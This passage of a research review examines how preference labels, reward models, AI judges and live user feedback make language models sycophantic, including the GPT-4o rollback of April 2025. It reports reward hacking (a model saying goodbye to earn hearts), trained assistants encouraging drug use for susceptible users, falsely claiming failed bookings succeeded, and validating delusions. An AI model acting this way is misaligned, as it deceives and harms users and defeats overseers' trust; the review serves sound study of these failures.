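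Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also gives the label. This is plausible, since most of the motives that make agreement pleasant apply only to the prompt's author. Sharma and colleagues similarly expected that using crowd-workers who did not hold the misconceptions would make the judgments more reliable.

The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims and the rise with high stakes both fit it. The overall gap doesn't fit, because it was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. The *Science* experiments on quarrels don't clearly support it either, since flattery raised ratings somewhat less in people's own conflicts than in imagined ones.

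Neither Sharma's experiment nor the comparison of datasets tests the conjecture directly. A direct test would show the same two replies to the person who wrote the prompt and to strangers, then compare their choices. It would need some prompts where the writer is right and some where the writer is wrong, because the writer may know things that a stranger doesn't. For example, the entrepreneur might reject a criticism of her courier costs because she has the contract in front of her. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data from a live product would contain more of this bias than labels from hired workers.

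### Flattery that comes before the labels

Preference labels can explain only the flattery that a model picks up after developers start to use them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much flattery models showed before then. They studied three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) with a version available from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question under pressure. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and the third was *ELEPHANT*.

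In nine comparisons, covering three models on three tests each, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. Much of the sycophancy was present well before preference training. On the opinion test, where the model had to pick one of two options, the base models took the user's side about 72% of the time. After fine-tuning on example answers, the rate was between 80% and 92%.

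Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. But the open models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them directly on preference pairs, without the separate reward model used in classic RLHF. Such open projects also often get their pairs from AI judges, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of human labels.

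Human preference labels can make a model sycophantic even before its own preference training, if it trains on example answers from older models that learned from such labels.

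## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

Suppose labellers compare two replies to the baking entrepreneur's plan, one confirming her $19 margin and one correcting it, and choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Training on this mild preference could raise the share of replies in which a model agrees with her from 30% to 76%. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how this happens and when the same kind of training makes a model agree less.

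### From labels to a reward gap

A reward model has to use the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse, working from how often a reply wins to the difference in score:

r(agree) − r(correct) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here r is the reward, P is the share of comparisons that the agreeing reply wins, and ln is the natural logarithm. If P is 62%, the reward gap for her prompt is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5.

Collecting labels on both sides of an issue doesn't remove a preference for agreement. If labellers favour answers that agree with the user, they will favour a "yes" whether the user thinks driverless cars are safe or dangerous. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement itself, whichever side the user takes.

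A real reward model won't fit the labels perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues show that a large enough preference persists despite the error. For example, suppose all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, and the model's predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. If every agreeing reply beats every correction 62% of the time, their bound still guarantees a gap of at least 0.18.

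### What training does with the gap

In the next stage, the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards without straying too far from the starting model. Written as a formula, the training maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The prompt is x and the reply is y. The model in training is π, which gives every possible reply a probability, and π_base is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the training, and a larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from π_base.

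This problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. It then divides by Z, the average weight across the starting model's replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

In the entrepreneur's case, let every correction earn a reward of 0 and every agreeing reply 0.5. Only the difference matters. The starting model agrees 30% of the time. At β = 1, an agreeing reply has a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1:

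0.30 × 1.65 / (0.30 × 1.65 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 41%

At β = 4, the weight of an agreeing reply is e^2, or about 7.39, and the same calculation gives 76%. The increase comes from stronger training, since the labellers' preference hasn't changed.

The table repeats the calculation for other preferences, always starting from 30%.

| Labellers choose the agreeing reply | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 4 |
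|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 32% | 39% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 38% | 65% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 41% | 76% |

The 59% row is close to the overall preference for more agreeable replies in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Many users in those datasets were right, so the row doesn't predict how training on that data would affect false claims. The first row shows that the same process would make the model much more honest if labellers mildly preferred corrections.

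The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false claim before training. If it agreed only 2% of the time, training at β = 4 with a gap of 0.5 would raise this to 13%. If it never agreed, the rate would stay at zero, because in this solution training only changes how often the model gives replies it could already give.

### The covariance result

In the worked case, all agreeing replies earn the same reward. Real rewards vary within each group, and the main theorem by Shapira and colleagues covers that situation. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

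change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies have larger weights on average than the others. In the worked case at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136, and Z is about 1.195. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.114, the rise of about 11 percentage points from 30% to 41%.

When training is weak, the weight e^(β r) is close to 1 + β r, and the result becomes simpler:

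change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the starting model's rate of agreement. Everything on the right except the gap is positive, so weak training increases agreement if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative. Over many prompts, those where the model starts out agreeing about half the time count most, because the factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

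### When the average misleads

The average gap predicts the effect of strong training less reliably. Because the weights grow exponentially, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh all the others as β rises. Shapira and colleagues show this with an example in which every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while a correction usually gets 0 but occasionally gets much more.

Suppose one correction in a hundred receives a reward of 3. The average gap still favours agreement by 0.97. But at β = 3, that rare correction has a weight of about 8,100, compared with 20 for an agreeing reply. The table shows the results for a model that starts at 30%, and the results when the two kinds of reply swap rewards.

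| Strength of training | Agreement if one correction in 100 earns 3 | Agreement if one agreeing reply in 100 earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 49% | 16% |
| β = 2 | 39% | 23% |
| β = 3 | 9% | 64% |

The last column is more worrying. A developer who measured only the average gap would expect training to reduce flattery, and gentle training would reduce it. Stronger training would lead the assistant to give, most of the time, a once-rare flattering reply that the reward model badly overrates.

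Labellers can also prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average score gap is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and beat it once in 1,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 58.5% of comparisons overall, but the absurd replies score about 6.9 below the correction, which lowers the average gap to −0.13.

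Only very weak training would reduce agreement in that case. At β = 1, the model has almost stopped giving the absurd replies but gives the plausible ones more often, and it agrees 42% of the time. A 62% preference converts directly to a gap of 0.5 only because every agreeing reply in the worked case is equally likely to be preferred to a correction.

### Picking the best of several replies

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Researchers often use it as a cheap stand-in for training, since a larger N puts more pressure on the reward. The theorem for this method is

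change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

U is a reply's rank, expressed as the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher. Only the order of the rewards matters now, so a gap of 0.05 between agreeing replies and corrections has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. In the worked case, every agreeing reply outscores every correction, so the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N replies agrees. That happens 51% of the time with two replies and 76% with four.

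The effect is usually milder because the scores of agreeing and disagreeing replies overlap. If the agreeing reply scored higher in only 62% of pairs containing one of each, choosing the higher-scoring of two replies would raise agreement from 30% to about 35%.

### Gaps in real reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

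For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 using three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging in size from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user only suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so size made little difference within this range. On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the corrections scored at least as well on average, so these reward models mostly favoured the truth.

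The 30% to 40% figure is a rough estimate of how often reward models favour flattery. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident, encouraging prose would show a positive gap for that reason alone. Some prompts also have no false claim to correct. In one of the paper's three printed examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies often use much larger reward models, whose gaps could be wider or narrower.

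The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how stronger selection affects agreement. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N selection to ordinary replies from a different model. As N grew, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group.

This result follows partly from the test's design, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning replies. But the test also shows that a gap measured on replies written under instructions predicts the direction for replies that another model writes without such instructions, so measuring the gap is a practical check to run before training.

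There is less evidence from actual reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues compared one publicly available model with a version trained with reinforcement learning and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. One pair of models isn't enough to show that a reward gap caused the increase.

The split between prompts may also help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in some comparisons and lowered it in others. If a reward favours agreement on some questions and correction on others, the overall change depends on which questions the test includes. The theory assumes unlimited labels and training that reaches the exact optimum, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

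### A penalty on agreement

If a reward gap causes the increase, subtracting the gap from the reward for agreeing replies should stop it. In the worked case, a penalty of 0.5 on agreeing replies leaves both kinds of reply with a reward of 0. Their weights are then equal, and the model agrees 30% of the time at β = 1, β = 4 and any other strength.

Shapira and colleagues derive the general version. They consider all the models that agree with a false claim no more often than the starting model did, and look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Developers could obtain it by training on the reward r − λA for prompts that contain a false claim, where

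λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight e^(β r) of the agreeing replies and m₀ is that of the corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, λ is zero, because training would not have increased agreement. In the example where one flattering reply in a hundred has a reward of 3, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but at β = 3 the penalty must be about 0.47. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer trains. Calculating it separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose one shared penalty, which keeps agreement from rising on average but can be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

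The penalty only restores the starting model's 30% and does not lower it. This limits its value if much of the flattery arises before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found in small open models.

A penalty for agreement also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A detector could easily catch "you're right," but the entrepreneur's assistant can accept her false profit margin without saying so, by writing a marketing plan based on it. A model trained with this penalty may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer must also know which claims are false. Otherwise the penalty would also punish the assistant for correctly confirming that four deliveries at $9 each cost $36.

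Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it. They leave open whether it preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than cruder corrections do.

### An earlier trial of a penalty

A related method already had some experimental support. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe to give each reply a sycophancy score. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the reward model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes a reply. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of the score from the reward.

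The researchers first trained the probe only on opinion questions, and it gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, even with a fact such as the earth being round. They then added questions with right answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. With about 400 examples in all, the probe classified 94% of held-out cases correctly.

In the test, an assistant commented on each poem three times, once without knowing the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the comments made after each opinion were more positive than the comment made without one. The score is the percentage of comments that were more positive after the user liked the poem, minus the percentage that were more positive after the user disliked it. An assistant that ignores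 the user's opinion scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 100.

Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N selection with up to 32 replies instead of reinforcement learning. They tested it on feedback about 300 poems, using a reward model called UltraRM. Selecting on the ordinary reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely as N grew, while selecting on the penalised reward made it follow the opinion less.

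Not every reward model favours flattery. Starling-RM, a second reward model, reduced sycophancy even with its ordinary reward, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the model may have been too small to learn to favour flattery, or that its training data may have contained less human bias because the preferences were synthetic.

Best-of-N selection is a limited stand-in for training. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning with Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from, although best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced sycophancy. The increase was small and measured on only 100 poems, so it may be noise. But the two methods weight rewards differently, so their effects can differ.

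The poem test measures consistency, which is only part of honest feedback. An assistant that called every poem a masterpiece would get a perfect score. The researchers had also labelled neutral comments on the example poems as the honest ones, so the penalty may favour bland feedback even when a poem deserves praise. They did not measure whether the selected feedback was accurate or useful. The trial supports the general idea of penalising sycophancy in the reward, but it did not use the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived.

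### When an AI judge sets the reward

Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid labellers' biases by using explicit rules or supervision by another model. But an AI judge needs instructions, and those can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with rubrics, the written criteria a judge uses to assess a reply.

The researchers began with about 3,600 values from a catalogue based on real conversations between people and AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy. For each of the 200 highest-rated values, it then predicted which of two replies a judge who prized that value would choose in each of 20 test scenarios. The researchers kept 20 values for which the imagined judge usually chose the sycophantic reply, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

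Another model wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite, "suppressed" rubric, which for supportiveness favoured honest, critical assessment.

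The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, once with each of the 40 rubrics and once with a neutral one. For every training prompt, the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training favoured the replies that scored above the average for the eight. After 1,000 steps, each version answered the same roughly 3,300 messages designed to invite flattery. The researchers then counted inappropriate agreement with the grader they had used on preference labels, rather than the judge from training.

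| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 36.93% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped. This fits the theory's prediction that more optimisation enlarges a preference already in the reward.

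About a third of the difference came from the suppressed rubrics making the model less agreeable, so stressing a value added only about 2 points compared with the neutral rubric. The effect is small considering how blunt some of the rubrics were. The user compliance rubric favours replies that "never push back or express disagreement", yet it raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.73 points over its opposite. In the worked case's terms, moving a model from 36.93% to 39.88% requires β times the reward gap to equal about 0.12, a quarter of the value needed to move the entrepreneur's assistant from 30% to 41%.

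Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values to make the effect easy to see, so the 2.95 points are not an estimate of a typical rubric's effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, stressing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity reduced it. The results come from one small model and one training method, and the researchers note that larger models or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model might weaken the effect.

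## Thumbs, retention and A/B tests as training and launch signals

A company with millions of users can find out which replies people like without hired labellers or an AI judge, by counting thumbs-up ratings or tracking how long people keep talking and whether they come back. This feedback costs almost nothing and comes from the people who use the product, but it differs from paid labels in ways that matter for flattery.

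### What live feedback leaves out

Users rarely rate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand on Meta's AI chatbot gets a heart. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, and users often give one as a friendly way to end a chat. Someone who asks for a tax deadline and gets it will probably leave without rating the answer.

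Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. Chai Research runs an app for chatting with invented characters and asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84.3% of these ratings were four stars and 1.6% were one star.

A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another, and in a long conversation the user may be reacting to something the assistant wrote earlier. But when Han and colleagues discarded one reply from each pair in a public set of paired labels and trained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy at picking the preferred reply was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the pairs.

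Timing is harder to fix, since users usually give a rating before they find out whether the advice was any good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a model usually has no information about the hired labeller who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases labellers on average. Users, by contrast, reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk, so training on their feedback can teach a model to treat different kinds of people differently.

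Retention avoids some of these problems because it covers every user, including those who never press a button. But to learn how many people return after 30 days, a company has to keep the same model running that long, so most tests rely on quicker measures.

### Chai: rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai's characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and the company openly aimed to make them engaging. In 2023 they ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

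Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model on what users did after each reply. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent more messages, and in another, if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. A third version required both. The app then generated four replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection that leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

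In a 30-day trial, new users got a chatbot with one of the three reward models or with none. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a different reply | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
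| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and this "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. But the two figures come from different trials, and in the one that raised retention by 30.3%, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, which suggests that avoiding replies people disliked mattered more than prolonging each session. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

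These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If 10 users in 100 would have returned on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase means about 13 did. The preprint also has "X%" in places where a result should be, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

Conversation length reflects more than the quality of replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. Ratings were a weak guide to behaviour. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

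The trial by Irvine and colleagues shows that a company can turn ordinary user behaviour into a reward and raise retention with it, even using an inexpensive reward model. The trial did not measure flattery or show which qualities of the replies brought people back. A character can keep someone talking by agreeing with them, but also by being funny or by stopping at a tense point in a story.

### Meta: training a model to earn hearts

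Han and colleagues trained the assistant itself. They first looked for a reaction that correlated with retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using Meta AI. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

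This is a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to return. If the heart rate means the share of messages that get a heart, the correlation describes a difference of 10 percentage points, which is a hundred times the average rate of 0.1%. Raising that average to 0.128% would then correspond to odds of staying only about 0.02% higher. Han and colleagues report live trial results for hearts and list training directly on retention as future work.

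Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart, using a million examples from real conversations. To check it, they scored the replies of ten earlier candidate models to the same 10,000 prompts. The candidates' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in their A/B tests. The reward model could therefore help decide which models to launch as well as train them. They recommend using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mainly measures a positive tone.

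They trained three versions of Llama 3 70B on a combination of three rewards, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at a different weight in each version. They then tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
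| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person can send many.

Han and colleagues report falls in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 implies that Meta's labellers would prefer the baseline's reply roughly 56% of the time, so they would find the version with the most hearts only somewhat less helpful.

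The tone changed most. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people give hearts at the end of a chat, and the model learned to bring chats to an end. In one sample, a user says hello and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Chai's reward for longer conversations would have discouraged this, so two measures of approval can push a model in opposite directions.

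Han and colleagues did not test whether the new versions agreed with false claims more often. Their reward model gives some reason for concern, though, because it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also penalized justified refusals, since users seldom like being refused. Such a reward does little to encourage an assistant to correct the entrepreneur's delivery costs, so the other rewards must encourage it.

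### When a small minority rewards bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied a more dangerous possibility, that some users might reward advice that harms them. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the assistant.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

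The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, leaving only 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the conversations did not describe these users as gullible.

Such a model is hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same as the original. The problem could also be invisible in ordinary A/B results, or the model could even come out ahead, because the users it harms are the ones pressing thumbs-up.

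Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying but more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the results cannot show how many real users would do the same. The researchers concede that one setting, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. User feedback was the main reward in this training, whereas Meta gave hearts a modest weight alongside helpfulness and safety. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, so the first model's small size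 doesn't explain the result.

If even a few people reward harmful replies, and their messages distinguish them from other users, training on feedback can teach a model to identify them. Williams and colleagues argue that such a minority plausibly exists, which seems reasonable, but its size is unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of live feedback going wrong involved a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's first account of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared in the week of the withdrawal, and a fuller one followed on 2 May 2025.

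The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before launch, the new model generally did well on test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the staff who tried the model by hand, a step OpenAI informally calls a vibe check, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had not told these testers to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance.

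OpenAI then had to decide whether to rely on the good numbers or on a few people's impressions. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

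In its first account, OpenAI blames the failure on a focus on short-term feedback while it was trying to make the default personality more intuitive, and says it had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In its second, more specific account, which it calls an early assessment, OpenAI suggests that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

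Separate tests could miss this. Suppose the reward for correcting the entrepreneur's delivery costs is 0.4 higher than the reward for praising her plan, and two changes to training each cut that difference by 0.25. With either change alone, the correction still earns a reward 0.15 higher, but with both, the praise earns 0.1 more and further training favours it.

OpenAI promised to change how it trains and launches models:

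- It would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to staff who try a model by hand.
- It would consider an early testing phase for users who volunteer.
- It would give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses.
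- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

### What outsiders can check

The release and withdrawal are public, and anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the replies, but the causes are harder to verify. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards, the size of the lead in the A/B test or the number of testers who had doubts. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of two models trained identically except for the thumbs reward, but OpenAI has not released one.

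The accounts also don't make clear exactly what was new. The first describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second says the update added a reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but neither explains the difference.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes puzzling emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received in March 2025. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The emails came weeks before OpenAI added the thumbs reward in its April update, so that reward can't be the whole explanation for such conversations.

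Meta's experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because its published figures show that adding a reward for user reactions can change a model's tone and reduce its helpfulness. It also suggests why the A/B test gave no warning. When a model has been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, counting those ratings shows whether the training worked, but not whether the ratings were a good target. The testers' unease therefore deserved more weight than it got in the decision.

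### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Companies can also study old ratings to see what their users reward. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's 2023 study of preference labels, did this with more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their own moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions.

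The first of these most often took the form of sycophantic validation, as when Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Severe cases are rare. From a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025, Anthropic estimates that they occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

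The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in the flagged conversations with the share across all rated conversations. They looked separately at conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

| What was at risk | Ratings when harm was possible | Ratings when there were signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
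| Accurate beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| The user's own moral judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions that fit the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The last two rows don't quite show that users changed their minds once they had acted, because the two columns cover different sets of conversations and nobody asked the same people to rate the same advice twice. The classifier also used regret as one of the signs of harm, so the definition partly accounts for the low ratings in those rows. The figure for moral judgments may also rest on few cases, since the sample of 1.5 million conversations contained no detected example of that harm.

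The first row is more informative. People who had taken on false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated those conversations well, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A company that waited for later feedback before training on it would learn about messages users regretted sending, but not about mistakes they never discovered.

The ratings have other limits. People who press the buttons are not typical users, and Anthropic suspects that they over-report both very good and very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and users never saw what a more careful assistant would have written. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they checked, so the higher ratings don't simply come from people rating some subjects, such as relationship advice, more generously.

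The researchers also tested whether a reward model used for training would produce the same bias as users' ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic replies. This reward model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

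Disempowering replies can be hard to distinguish from helpful ones. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating first and then going back to an urgent report. The reward model scored the reply that gave firm instructions, which the researchers count as disempowering, higher than the one that left the decision to the user. Many people would consider the firm reply good help for someone too tired to think, so some of the extra thumbs-up ratings in the flagged conversations may reflect a reasonable wish for a direct answer.

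## How companies set a default personality, and how users reacted

On 7 August 2025, about three months after withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people got a less flattering assistant at once, but there was no control group to show what caused their reactions.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. OpenAI had written new tests for sycophancy and had trained GPT-5 not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

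Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-results site, gives more exact figures of 5.2% for the main model and 4% for the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI also looked at live use, and Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary falls in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are roughly in line with the 64% fall on the test prompts, from 14.5% to 5.2%.

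OpenAI acknowledged that "at times, reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction," adding that GPT-5 also brought other measurable gains. It gave no satisfaction figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the new default lowered users' approval in testing, or by how much.

Outside testers confirmed the improvement but still found plenty of flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in the interfaces people actually use, found more pushback and less sycophancy in conversations with ChatGPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

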